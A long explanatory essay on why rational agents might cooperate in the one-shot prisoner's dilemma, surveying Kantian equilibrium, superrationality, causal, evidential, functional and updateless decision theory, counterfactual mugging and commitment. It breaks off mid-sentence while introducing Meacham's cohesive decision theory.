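Roemer's cooperator cares only about his own payoff, unlike Harsanyi's utilitarian, who cares about the average payoff, and the team reasoner, who cares about the group's. In *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2017) has each player ask "What's the strategy I'd like both of us to play?" Row would rather get 3 from mutual cooperation than 1 from mutual defection, so his answer is to cooperate. Roemer calls this Kantian optimization, after Kant's principle that one should act only on a maxim one could will to become a universal law.

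A simple Kantian equilibrium is a strategy which, among all the cases where everybody does the same thing, gives each player the highest payoff. Roemer lets the players choose how likely they are to cooperate. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each expects

3*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p*,

which is highest when *p* is 1. Both therefore cooperate for certain.

This changes if the 4 is replaced with 7. Each player then expects 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is five-sixths, so a Kantian defects one time in six. He expects about 3.08, slightly more than the 3 he would get from certain cooperation. A single chooser would still prefer the lopsided arrangement, which averages 3.5. Roemer's players can't choose it because each considers only cases where both follow the same strategy, and they have no shared coin to tell them who should defect. Bosch-Domènech and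 Silvestre (2019) make a related criticism, arguing that Roemer's equilibrium works well as a theory of cooperation when each person's action consistently helps or consistently harms the others, but not when people need to divide up tasks.

Within these limits, Roemer proves that the result is efficient, in the sense that no other pair of probabilities would be better for one player without being worse for the other. Suppose there were such a pair, and consider the player who cooperates at least as often as the other. If the other player raised her probability to match his, he would do at least as well as before. Both would then be following the same strategy, and he would have no less than in the Kantian equilibrium. Since that equilibrium was already the best of the cases where both do the same, the supposed improvement leads to a contradiction. (If he gains nothing at either step, the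 probabilities must already have been equal, and then neither player can have gained.)

Roemer has also defined Kantian equilibrium in terms of changes that everybody would copy. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* gives the example of people fishing on a lake, where each hour one person works makes the others' hours less productive. A fisher thinks he may work 10 percent more only if he would be happy for the others to work 10 percent more too. The fishers are in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium when none would like everybody to change their hours by the same factor.

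In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection passes the multiplicative test along with mutual cooperation. If both players cooperate with probability zero, multiplying their probabilities by any factor changes nothing, so neither would gain. Mutual defection fails if the players instead consider adding the same amount to both probabilities, because going from 0 to 0.1 would raise each player's payoff from 1 to 1.2. So the answer to "Would I like everybody to do the same?" can depend on what counts as the same. Roemer's efficiency result for the multiplicative version applies only when everyone starts above zero.

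### Imagined groups

Another problem is that people differ. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (Kordonis, 2016) quotes Woody Allen's joke that Kant would have us order lunch as if for everyone on earth, though the man next to us may not eat guacamole. Similarly, a strong fisher with a good boat shouldn't expect a weak one to work the same hours or agree to whatever suits the strong one.

Kordonis solves this by having each player choose, from behind a veil of ignorance, a strategy that assigns an action to every type of person. Each player imagines belonging to a group whose members all follow that strategy, while everyone outside the group carries on as before. He picks the strategy that gives the group's members the best average outcome, then takes the action it assigns to his own type. When every player's action is the one his imagined group would assign to him, Kordonis calls the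 result an r-Kant-Nash equilibrium.

The size of the imagined group determines how far people cooperate. If each player's group contains only himself, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If it contains everybody, the result is the one Harsanyi would choose, or Rawls's if the group cares only about its worst-off member. Kordonis offers his equilibria as an alternative to Roemer's, rather than using the veil to choose among Roemer's. He objects that Roemer's equilibria depend on what people were doing before and can be very unfair to some of them.

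In his fishing example, the fishers are all alike. If each imagines that a fraction *α* of the others will follow his strategy, he works 1/(3 + *α*) units. Selfish fishers each work 1/3 of a unit and gain 0.111. If *α* is one half, they work 2/7 and gain 0.122, and if it is 1, they work 1/4 and gain 0.125. So when each imagines that half of the others will follow, the fishers get about four-fifths of the possible improvement over selfish fishing.

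Kordonis's model has a very large number of players, but he suggests that group membership could be random in smaller games. Suppose Row imagines that Column copies him with probability *α* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. With the standard payoffs, he gains two units by cooperating if she copies him and loses one if she doesn't. He therefore cooperates if *α* is more than one third. The veil has no effect here because Row and Column have no differences to average over.

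### Why not defect anyway?

Suppose Row has accepted one of these theories' answers. He agrees that mutual cooperation is the best pair of actions, and he expects Column to cooperate. He can still see that he would get 4 by defecting.

A rule utilitarian has a simple reason not to defect, at least with the standard payoffs. Defecting would lower the average payoff from 3 to 2, and he cares about the average. This is a good reason for him, but it means that, given his real aims, he wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Harsanyi can tell a self-interested Row only that a morally motivated person would cooperate, and Row may agree and still defect.

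Defenders of team reasoning reply that the question comes from a different point of view. Gold and Sugden argue that nobody can reason as an individual agent and as part of a larger agent at the same time. While Row is thinking as "we", there is no separate "I" whose gain could count against the group's plan. This seems right, but Row can switch back to thinking as an individual, and the theory doesn't specify which point of view is correct. Bacharach claimed only that cooperating is rational for a player who identifies with the group, not that anyone ought to identify with it. Sugden doesn't even claim that his form of team reasoning is valid, only that people may endorse it. As Gold explains, neither of them applies the standards of instrumental rationality to how a player comes to think as part of a team.

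Switching also matters much more here than in Hi-Lo. In Hi-Lo, a player who has worked out that "we" should choose high and then goes back to thinking about himself still wants to choose high if he expects the other player to. In the prisoner's dilemma, he wants to defect. Team reasoning can therefore help self-interested people settle on one of several equilibria, but in the dilemma it has to keep them from pursuing their individual interests. Being sure that the other player will cooperate doesn't help with this, because although Row then knows he won't get 0, he also knows he can get 4 by defecting.

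Roemer comes closest to what the veil argument needs, because his players keep their ordinary wants and change only the way they optimize. But he doesn't think this makes cooperation rational for two strangers who meet once. He writes that "Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of the truly one-shot game." He thinks people ask the Kantian question when they have reason to trust one another, and act on the answer because they believe it is the right thing to do. He gives the example of recycling, which many people do even where nobody would notice if they stopped. Some recycle only if enough of their neighbors do, and he calls them conditional Kantians.

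Some evidence suggests that the presence of another person matters. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre gave subjects a choice with the same payoffs as a prisoner's dilemma but with no other person involved, and all of them took the dominant option. In an earlier experiment with a real partner, 28 percent cooperated. Those subjects were therefore probably not cooperating because they failed to see that defecting paid more. The result doesn't show which theory is right, though, since people who cared about their partners would behave the same way.

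A self-interested Row could use the Kantian calculation if Column really were likely to copy him. If the chance of that were better than one in three, cooperating would give him a higher expected payoff. But Kordonis calls his groups "purely imaginary", and his players know that the others won't all follow their strategy. For self-interest to justify cooperating, Row would need some actual connection between his choice and Column's.

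## Does similar reasoning make the two choices one?

Two people who reason alike might have the connection that imagined groups lack. Suppose Row and Column are equally rational, know the same payoff table, and know all this about each other. Row can then argue that Column will reach the same conclusion he does, so he will get 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. Since he cares only about his own payoff, he cooperates.

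Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces this symmetry argument to Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 without arguing very hard for it and later supported a different solution. Lawrence Davis discussed it in a philosophy journal in 1977. It reached a much larger audience through the magazine columns that Hofstadter (1983) collected with *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

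### The same sum in two places

Hofstadter compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Both will write 39, though neither has any influence on the other. If the girl first gets 49 and then corrects herself, she also changes her mind about what the boy wrote, but she doesn't imagine that his answer has changed. Similarly, Hofstadter says, if reasoning alone dictates an answer in the prisoner's dilemma, every rational thinker will arrive at it. So either they all cooperate or they all defect, and each is better off if they all cooperate.

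He knew that to many people this sounded like a belief in "voodoo". He replied that it requires only that valid reasoning is the same for everybody, not telepathy or a strange kind of causation. He would cooperate even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes on his desk.

Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. Superrational players choose whatever is best if all of them choose it, which sometimes means rolling a die. In one of his puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't communicate. Anyone may claim the prize by telegram, but nobody gets it unless exactly one telegram arrives. If all twenty send one, they get nothing, and the same is true if none do. The superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die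 and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up, which gives each of them a chance of just under 2 percent. (Someone whose roll fails will be tempted to send a telegram anyway. Hofstadter answers that such a person never really decided to abide by the die.)

He also tried the prisoner's dilemma on twenty of his friends. Each sent him a single choice, which counted against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector got $5 against a cooperator, who got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to make as much money for themselves as possible and not to consult anyone.

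Hofstadter expected most of them to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to symmetry. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments had shown how well cooperation can do in repeated games, defected without hesitation.

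Scott Buresh used himself as a sample of the group. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he predicted that six or seven people would cooperate. He calculated that he would make about three times as much by defecting against such a group, and he defected. His prediction was very good. Hofstadter complains that Buresh should have expected the others to make the same calculation, but Buresh's reasoning shows that people can be alike without their choices being linked. He used the similarity to estimate how many would cooperate, then treated that number as fixed when making his own choice.

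The experiment suggests that clever people with similar information can differ a good deal. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random had only about a 56 percent chance of having given the same answer. But the experiment wasn't a fair test of superrationality, because his letter didn't stress, as he later wished it had, that everyone was rational and knew the others were.

### Mutual defection is symmetric too

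An orthodox game theorist can agree that two rational players will make the same choice and still expect both to defect, since mutual defection is symmetric too.

The comparison with arithmetic doesn't help Hofstadter. Suppose every schoolchild will get $57 if the correct answer to the division problem is 49, and $19 if it is 39. They all want it to be 49 and know they will all get the same answer, but this gives none of them a reason to write 49. If defecting is already shown to be rational by dominance, it is just as pointless to wish that rational people had all reached a different conclusion.

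Hofstadter could answer that the rational choice in a game depends on what follows from each option, whereas the answer to a division problem doesn't depend on what anybody gains from it. That seems right. But his opponents think only the effects of a choice "follow" from it, while he also counts what the choice reveals about other people's choices. The disagreement is easiest to see when the two players are exactly alike.

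### Playing against an exact copy

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a one-shot dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, such as two runs of the same program. Each knows the other is identical, and they can't communicate.

With the standard payoffs, defecting is one unit better at any fixed probability that the copy will cooperate, so a CDT agent defects. An EDT agent uses a different probability for each action, because the copy is certain to make the same choice. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

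A defender of CDT will point out that the copy is in another room and may have made its choice an hour ago. Somebody who could see that choice would advise Row to defect, whatever it was. Row's cooperating would be good news about the copy, but it wouldn't make the copy cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing an act for the good news it brings "managing the news".

In the usual example of the mistake, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a liking for cigarettes and a fatal disease. Refusing a cigarette might be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion if you did. Giving up smoking for this reason would be silly, yet EDT seems to recommend it.

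Defenders of EDT reply that a CDT agent bases its choice on expectations it knows to be wrong. If it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its copy will cooperate, it values cooperating at 0.03, even though it would certainly get 3 if it cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that CDT holds the copy's action fixed while varying the agent's own, although it is logically impossible for the two to differ.

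In the smoking lesion case, someone who already feels like smoking has evidence of the lesion, and lighting the cigarette adds no more. This reply is known as the tickle defense. It doesn't give an agent a reason to defect against an exact copy, because however much the agent knows about its own inclinations, it can still infer the copy's choice from its own final choice.

In *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, King uses an example with vouchers to argue that causation can't be what matters. Carol pays $10 for your voucher if you chose a blue one and $1 if you didn't, plus $5 if the voucher is red. Choosing blue earns $10 and choosing red earns $6, so everybody should choose blue. Dave makes almost the same offer, but he looks at the state of the universe yesterday and pays according to which voucher that state would cause you to choose. King thinks the two offers are equivalent.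 A CDT agent chooses blue with Carol but red with Dave, because it can't affect yesterday. A defender of CDT would say it is right to treat the offers differently, so the example is unlikely to change anybody's mind, but it shows that the dispute isn't specific to copies.

The dispute also resembles one about Newcomb's problem. You may take either a closed box or both that box and a thousand dollars you can see. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prisoner's dilemma can have the same structure. Let cooperating put a million dollars in the other player's box, and let defecting put a thousand in your own pocket. Each player then faces a closed box whose contents someone like him has already settled. (Some philosophers, including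 Susan Hurley, think that the two puzzles differ in important ways.)

Against an exact copy, the argument for cooperating seems stronger than the argument for defecting. Defecting is attractive because it offers a chance of getting 4, and Row knows he can't get 4 against a copy. The orthodox reply to the complaint that "irrational" pairs do better was that no player can choose which pair to be in. That reply is much less convincing when Row is certain to be paired with somebody who does whatever he does.

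### How much similarity is enough?

Few opponents are exact copies, so an evidential reasoner needs to know how likely a match has to be. Suppose Column's move matches Row's with probability *q*, whichever move he makes. If he cooperates, he gets 3 when she matches him and 0 when she doesn't, so he expects 3*q*. If he defects, he gets 1 when she matches him and 4 when she doesn't, so he expects

*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*.

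Cooperating is better when 3*q* is more than 4 − 3*q*, or when *q* is more than two-thirds. At 90 percent, he expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting. At 60 percent, he expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting, so he should defect.

For other payoffs, let *T* be what a player gets for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector. The same comparison shows that an evidential reasoner should cooperate when

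*q* > (*T* − *S*) / [(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)].

The first difference, *T* − *S*, is how much more a player gets by defecting than by cooperating when the moves don't match. The second, *R* − *P*, is how much more a player gets by cooperating than by defecting when they match.

King's threshold of 75 percent is based on prison sentences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years. If each year counts as a loss of one, *T* − *S* is 3 and *R* − *P* is 1, so the threshold is 3/4. In the story that opens his post, however, the lone cooperator gets 4 years, which raises *T* − *S* to 4 and the threshold to 80 percent.

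| Payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) | Used by | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|
| **4, 3, 1, 0** | Standard payoffs | 67% |
| **5, 3, 1, 0** | Hofstadter | 71% |
| **3, 2, 1, 0** | Howard; Soares and Fallenstein | 75% |
| **0, −1, −2, −3** | King's footnote | 75% |
| **0, −1, −2, −4** | King's opening story | 80% |

These figures assume that a match is equally likely whichever move Row makes. Without that assumption, he has to ask how much more likely Column is to cooperate if he cooperates than if he defects. With the standard payoffs, each extra percentage point adds 0.03 to his expected payoff, and cooperating lowers his payoff by 1, so he should cooperate only if the difference is more than one third. For example, he might think that Column will certainly defect if he defects, but has a 40 percent chance of cooperating if he cooperates. He then expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from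 defecting, so he should cooperate even though she will probably defect.

The same one-third came up with Kordonis's imagined groups, where Column either copies Row or does what she would have done anyway. An online *Appendix* to a LessWrong post on superrational cooperation derives it for players who may really be linked this way, which it calls being "entangled". This is consistent with the two-thirds above. Suppose the chance of entanglement is exactly one-third and an unentangled Column is as likely to cooperate as to defect. The players then match whenever they are entangled and, by chance, in half of the remaining cases, which adds up to two-thirds.

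If the 4 becomes a 5, Row also has to guess what an unentangled Column would do. The threshold is one third if she would certainly defect and one half if she would certainly cooperate, because cooperating now lowers his payoff by 1 against a defector but by 2 against a cooperator. With the standard payoffs, it lowers his payoff by 1 either way, so the guess doesn't affect the threshold.

The similarity between the players' reasoning gives only an evidential reasoner a reason to cooperate. A CDT agent could believe that its opponent has a 99 percent chance of making the same choice and still defect, because its choice doesn't affect the opponent's.

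### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Correlation is easy to confuse with other reasons to cooperate, especially when the other player seems similar to us. The difference is easier to see when the players are strangers from distant civilizations who will never meet again. Suppose a player who cooperates accepts a 1 percent risk of death, while a player who defects imposes a 2 percent risk on the other. Each player is safer if he defects, but both face a 1 percent risk if they both cooperate and a 2 percent risk if they both defect.

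- **Kindness (*K*)** is how much a player values the other's survival compared with his own. Cooperating costs him 1 percent and saves the other 2 percent, so *K* is enough by itself if it is more than 0.5.
- **Correlation (*C*)** is how much more likely the other is to cooperate if he cooperates than if he defects, simply because they make decisions in similar ways.
- **Reciprocity (*R*)** is a further increase of the same kind that arises because the other player predicts his choice and responds to the prediction.

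An evidential reasoner should cooperate if *R* + *C* + *K* is more than 0.5. With the standard payoffs, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, the sum must exceed one third. Adding the terms slightly overstates the case for cooperating, because a kind player should also care about the payoff the other player loses by cooperating in return. The sum doesn't include any reason to make a commitment before the game begins.

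Reciprocity doesn't require the players to be alike. A careful psychologist might reason differently from Row, predict him very well, and cooperate only if she expects him to. His choice would then be good evidence about hers. Two people could also be very similar but unable to predict each other. Soares and Fallenstein mention an AI system whose programmers can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. The programmers needn't think like the system. But the accuracy of their prediction gives the system no reason to cooperate unless they also make their own choice depend on that prediction.

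For two strangers, *C* may well be very small. Both have been taken away from ordinary life to make an odd decision, so their choices probably have something in common, but Row may already know most of what that is. Suppose he has seen many people play the game and found that about 30 percent cooperate. His own choice will then hardly change his estimate for the next stranger, just as Buresh's final choice didn't change his estimate of how many of Hofstadter's friends would cooperate. The tickle defense, which evidential reasoners use to avoid giving up smoking, therefore also weakens their reason to cooperate with anyone who isn't a copy. (Some writers think that even tiny correlations become important if the universe contains enormous numbers of similar players.)

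### Almost the same

King argues that your reason to cooperate with a replica depends only on its making decisions about prisoner's dilemmas in the same way as you. You would have no less reason to cooperate if it had different hair or liked different food, so it doesn't need to be a full copy. He thinks that two rational players always make these decisions in the same way.

But "rational" is much looser than "identical". Two people can both be good at getting what they want and still differ in what they believe, how long they think, and which decision theory they use. A rational CDT agent and a rational EDT agent would make different choices against the same opponent. King says that perfect rationality, the ability to work out anything, leads to contradictions here, so he gives his players a high but limited ability to reason. Those limits can differ between players, so calling both rational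 doesn't guarantee that they will make the same choice.

Small differences can also be deliberate. Suppose Row cooperates with anyone who seems to reason as he does. Column copies his way of reasoning and adds one line: "Defect against the original." If Row can't detect the line, she gets 4 and he gets 0. The first comment under King's post raises a similar worry, that somebody could claim to follow the right decision theory, receive the cooperation and defect.

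A player facing an exact copy gains nothing by making a last-minute exception. If Row thinks, "She will cooperate, so this time I'll defect," his copy reasons the same way, and both get 1. He can exploit their similarity only if his reasoning differs from hers at the last moment. Row usually can't examine a stranger's final thoughts, so he needs some evidence that she isn't planning an exception too.

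Howard lets each program read the other's code, so that it can recognize a copy of itself and detect any added line. But a program that cooperates only with exact copies will also defect against one that differs by a few extra spaces. Howard suggests comparing only the part of each program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other respect. This also helps him answer the objection that two identical programs are one individual and so aren't playing a game. He says the two programs could be as distinct as human twins and still share the part that plays the dilemma.

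Harmless differences cause a more serious problem for functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is in use. Against an exact copy, it reasons that both will make whichever choice the procedure produces, so it cooperates without having to treat its action as mere evidence of what the copy will do. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that this reasoning is brittle because real agents have limited computing power and can only approximate the theory. If one agent used a different shortcut from the other, or ran more simulations, they would be using two procedures, and fixing the output of one wouldn't fix the output of the other. Each would then find that defecting dominates.

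An evidential version of the theory avoids this problem. If two approximations usually give the same answer, each agent's choice is still evidence about the other's, and they can cooperate if the correlation is strong enough. The agents may fail to cooperate if they are bad at recognizing the correlation or have developed in very different ways.

The post considers several ways to rescue FDT.

- The agents might happen to use the same approximation. But there are so many possible approximations that the chance of this is probably far too small.
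- They might follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a simple prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. The post replies that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in exactly the same place.
- Each might imagine that it is choosing the output of the ideal theory, which both are trying to follow. The post thinks that each would then expect the other to cooperate, defect to take advantage of this, and end up in mutual defection.

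The second reply seems too strict. It treats a decision theory as a table of situations and actions, so any difference between two tables makes them different theories. But two calculators that give different answers for very large numbers can still both compute 507 ÷ 13 correctly, and for the same reason. A commenter on the post objects more generally that agents model abstract procedures because doing so helps them predict what will happen. On this view, agents can choose a model in which two slightly different programs share the procedure that matters.

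Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognize its own procedure in an opponent written in another programming language. They also consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. The evidential calculation is easy, and with their payoffs it gives an expected value of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. But they say there is no satisfactory general account of how changing the output of one procedure would affect others that are merely similar to it. Until there is one, FDT gives a clear reason to cooperate with exact copies and a much less certain one to cooperate with anyone else.

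### Do people treat their choice as evidence?

If Row knows what Column has done, his own choice gives him no further evidence about it. An evidential reasoner should therefore defect if he knows her choice, whether she cooperated or defected. He might cooperate if he doesn't know, because then his choice can be evidence about hers.

Many people behave this way. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992 as *Thinking through uncertainty*, many subjects defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Psychologists call this a disjunction effect. It appears to violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would choose the same action whether or not something is true should also choose it without knowing.

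Shafir and Tversky conclude that people who face uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility. An evidential theorist could explain the choices without assuming this failure. King notes that the sure-thing principle holds only if your action doesn't affect the probability of the uncertain event. If Row's cooperating is strong enough evidence that Column has cooperated, Row can knowingly violate the principle and expect to do better. The choices fit either explanation, since they don't show whether the subjects thought matching choices were likely or didn't work through the possibilities.

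Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, used the same dilemma but asked subjects what they believed the other player would do, instead of controlling their beliefs. She found the effect again, and also found it in an asymmetric dilemma and in a single-equilibrium game that wasn't a dilemma. These results make the evidential explanation less attractive, because people show the effect even where there is no mutual cooperation to hope for. The results are easier to explain if uncertainty itself makes people reason differently.

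A 2021 replication by Ziano and colleagues tested a related study by the same two psychologists, about individual choices instead of games. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as mixed on its page *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. Ziano and colleagues found the effect in a problem about paying for information, where it was somewhat stronger than in the original study, but their results for a problem about choice under risk didn't match the original ones. Neither problem was a prisoner's dilemma, so the replication doesn't settle how reliable the effect is in that game.

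### One policy or two

The dilemma between exact copies is like the single chooser's problem because one procedure controls both players, so there is only one policy to choose. Soares and Fallenstein therefore approach it through decision theory, even though it has two players, and ask which action is best for a procedure to select.

The ordinary dilemma has two policies, as when Adam and Eve each wrote their own plan. If they think alike, they will probably write similar plans, but either could still write "defect" without changing the other's. Strong arguments for cooperating with a copy depend on the unequal outcomes being impossible, so they don't automatically carry over to this case. If Row and Column are only somewhat alike, those outcomes remain possible, and whether either should cooperate depends on how strongly their choices are correlated and on whether evidence of this kind should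 count at all.

According to step 2 of the veil argument, a player who didn't know his role would bind both players to cooperate. The difficulty was that he seemed to control only one of them. If Adam and Eve are exact copies, this difficulty largely disappears, because Eve's plan is sure to match Adam's. But when the payoff table is symmetric, copies who already know their roles have just as good a reason to cooperate. The support for step 2 therefore comes from their similarity, with or without the veil.

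The veil matters more when similar players are in different positions. If one copy learns that it is Row and the other that it is Column, and their payoffs differ, they are no longer solving the same problem, and the same procedure might give them different answers. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* suggests that they could avoid this, in the manner of Rawls and Harsanyi, by choosing a policy for both roles while ignoring which role is theirs. Both would then be solving the same problem again, and each could choose the policy "cooperate as Row and as Column", knowing that the other would choose it too. This works only if they keep following the policy when they know which player they are.

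## Why keep a commitment that was never made?

Suppose two copies both favor the policy "cooperate as Row and as Column". By the time they act, one knows that it is Row and the other that it is Column, and each must decide whether to keep following the policy. Step 3 of the veil argument, that a rational agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, is supposed to settle this. How plausible that step is depends on how much of the binding is hypothetical.

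- **Actual commitment:** the agent really made it. Row promised yesterday to cooperate.
- **Wanted commitment:** an earlier self would have made it, given the chance. Row never promised, but yesterday he would have been glad to.
- **Imaginary commitment:** nobody was ever in a position to make it. Row would have promised if he hadn't known he was Row, but he has always known.

The veil argument relies on an imaginary commitment. The best-known arguments for step 3 are about commitments the agent wanted, so a defender of the veil argument has to show that they also apply to imaginary ones.

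Even an actual commitment is puzzling if nobody enforces it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that an agent who acts on a past decision is in rational control, not moved by a mechanism that has taken over his body, and yet the decision seems to have some authority over him. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that binding oneself can mean either having an extra option now that leads to the same outcome as carrying out the plan would, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. An enforceable contract is close to an extra option, and it helps even a strictly orthodox agent. Willpower doesn't help him, because he would stop following his decision theory if he carried out a plan that violated it.

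### The ride out of the desert

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard example of a commitment someone wants to make. A traveler is dying in the desert and has no money with him. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay on arrival. The driver cares only about money and is very good at predicting what people will do. Once they reach the city, nobody can make the traveler pay.

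Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 units to the traveler and the payment costs him 10. If he is someone who would pay, the driver takes him and he ends up with 990. If he is someone who wouldn't, the driver leaves him and he gets 0.

In the city, however, he chooses between 990 for paying and 1,000 for walking away. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives him no new evidence about it. CDT and EDT agents would therefore both keep the money, and the driver, who foresees this, leaves them in the desert.

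The traveler would have accepted almost any means of binding himself to pay. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of updateless reasoning, quotes Joe Carlsmith, who would be willing to rig a bomb to blow off his own arm in the city unless he paid. Carlsmith wonders why, in that case, he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

The example is persuasive largely because payers do better in the actual world. They are alive because they are people who pay. A self-interested person can see the appeal of that without caring about anything that didn't happen.

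### The coin that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging removes this advantage. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes Omega, an honest being that can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game, and you will never meet Omega again.

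| If asked for $100, you would | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. If you had known about the game, you could have made paying an easy choice by signing a contract that cost you $1,000 if you refused. But you signed nothing, and paying now gains you nothing in the actual world. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that CDT and EDT agents refuse and a UDT agent pays.

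One reader of Nesov's post thought the case was less unusual than it looks. Suppose a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, so each is worth $5,000. While you are out, your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Other readers agreed that you owe him, but some pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob and want people to keep doing you favors like this. The person Omega asks for money has neither reason to pay.

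The blog post *“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) discusses a version by Scott Alexander in which the payment is $5 and the prize is a million dollars, so the average gain from being a payer is $499,997.50. Paying resembles charity in that the payer gives up a little so that somebody would get a great deal. But charity usually helps a person who exists, while the beneficiary here is you as you would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

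Defenders of paying often argue that if you want to be the sort of person who pays, you have to pay when somebody asks. A skeptic in the same discussion replied that the chances are no longer equal, because the coin has landed and he has lost, so he no longer has any reason to be that sort of person. This is the central disagreement about wanted commitments, and an agent that follows UDT pays.

### Choosing a policy by the prior

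Wei Dai, a computer engineer, introduced UDT in 2009. An agent following UDT does not ask which action is best given what it now knows.

1. List the possible policies. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make.
2. For each way the world might be, work out what would happen if the agent followed the policy. Include the effects on anyone who predicts the agent or runs a copy of it.
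3. Multiply the value of each result by the prior probability of that world, and add up the products.
4. Adopt the policy with the highest total. When an observation comes in, take the action that the policy assigns to it.

In symbols, the agent picks the policy *π* with the highest value of

*V*(*π*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, *π*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of a world, and *U*(*w*, *π*) is how good the result is if the agent follows *π* there. (Wei Dai's original version chose an action for one observation at a time. Choosing the whole policy at once is a later refinement.)

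Crucially, *P* never changes. In counterfactual mugging, the heads world and the tails world each have a weight of one half. When the agent sees Omega ask for money, it learns which entry of its policy to use, but the heads world keeps its weight. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes the agent as not even noticing that it is in the tails world. The agent considers both worlds, sees that its decision has consequences in each, and pays because the total is higher.

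Such an agent can still respond to evidence, because its policy can specify different actions after different observations. Suppose an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, drawn balls are not put back, and the agent has to estimate the chance that the next ball drawn is red. The best policy is to answer one half at first and four-ninths after one red ball has been drawn, as an agent who updated its probabilities would. The two methods differ only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another.

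Since the agent never updates, its choice depends heavily on its prior. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let *p* be the prior chance of meeting No-mega, and 1 − *p* the chance of meeting Omega. Payers average 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and refusers 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33 percent.

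An ordinary agent who met Omega would then ignore No-mega, but a UDT agent still has to consider how likely No-mega was. This is because refusing Omega would have been rewarded in the worlds where No-mega came instead. Defenders of UDT can fairly reply that there is no particular reason to expect No-mega, but "do what you would have committed to" is still an incomplete instruction unless it specifies the beliefs behind the commitment.

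### Would binding oneself have been a different problem?

Meacham reached a similar theory through academic decision theory. He starts with a principle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who think that bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. In their view, such results show only that being able to bind oneself is useful.

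One of their examples is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve, one at a time, within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9, though refusing every piece would have left her at 0. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

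Meacham rejects the excuse that Eve couldn't bind herself. He argues that a problem with binding options is a different problem, so doing well in it wouldn't excuse how she does in this one. Orthodox game theorists also point out that a contract would change the prisoner's dilemma into a different game, but they use this to explain why the players defect, while Meacham argues from it that a decision theory should do well even when no contract is available.

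His alternative, cohesive decision theory, has the agent choose among comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem it could face. The value of a strategy *s* is

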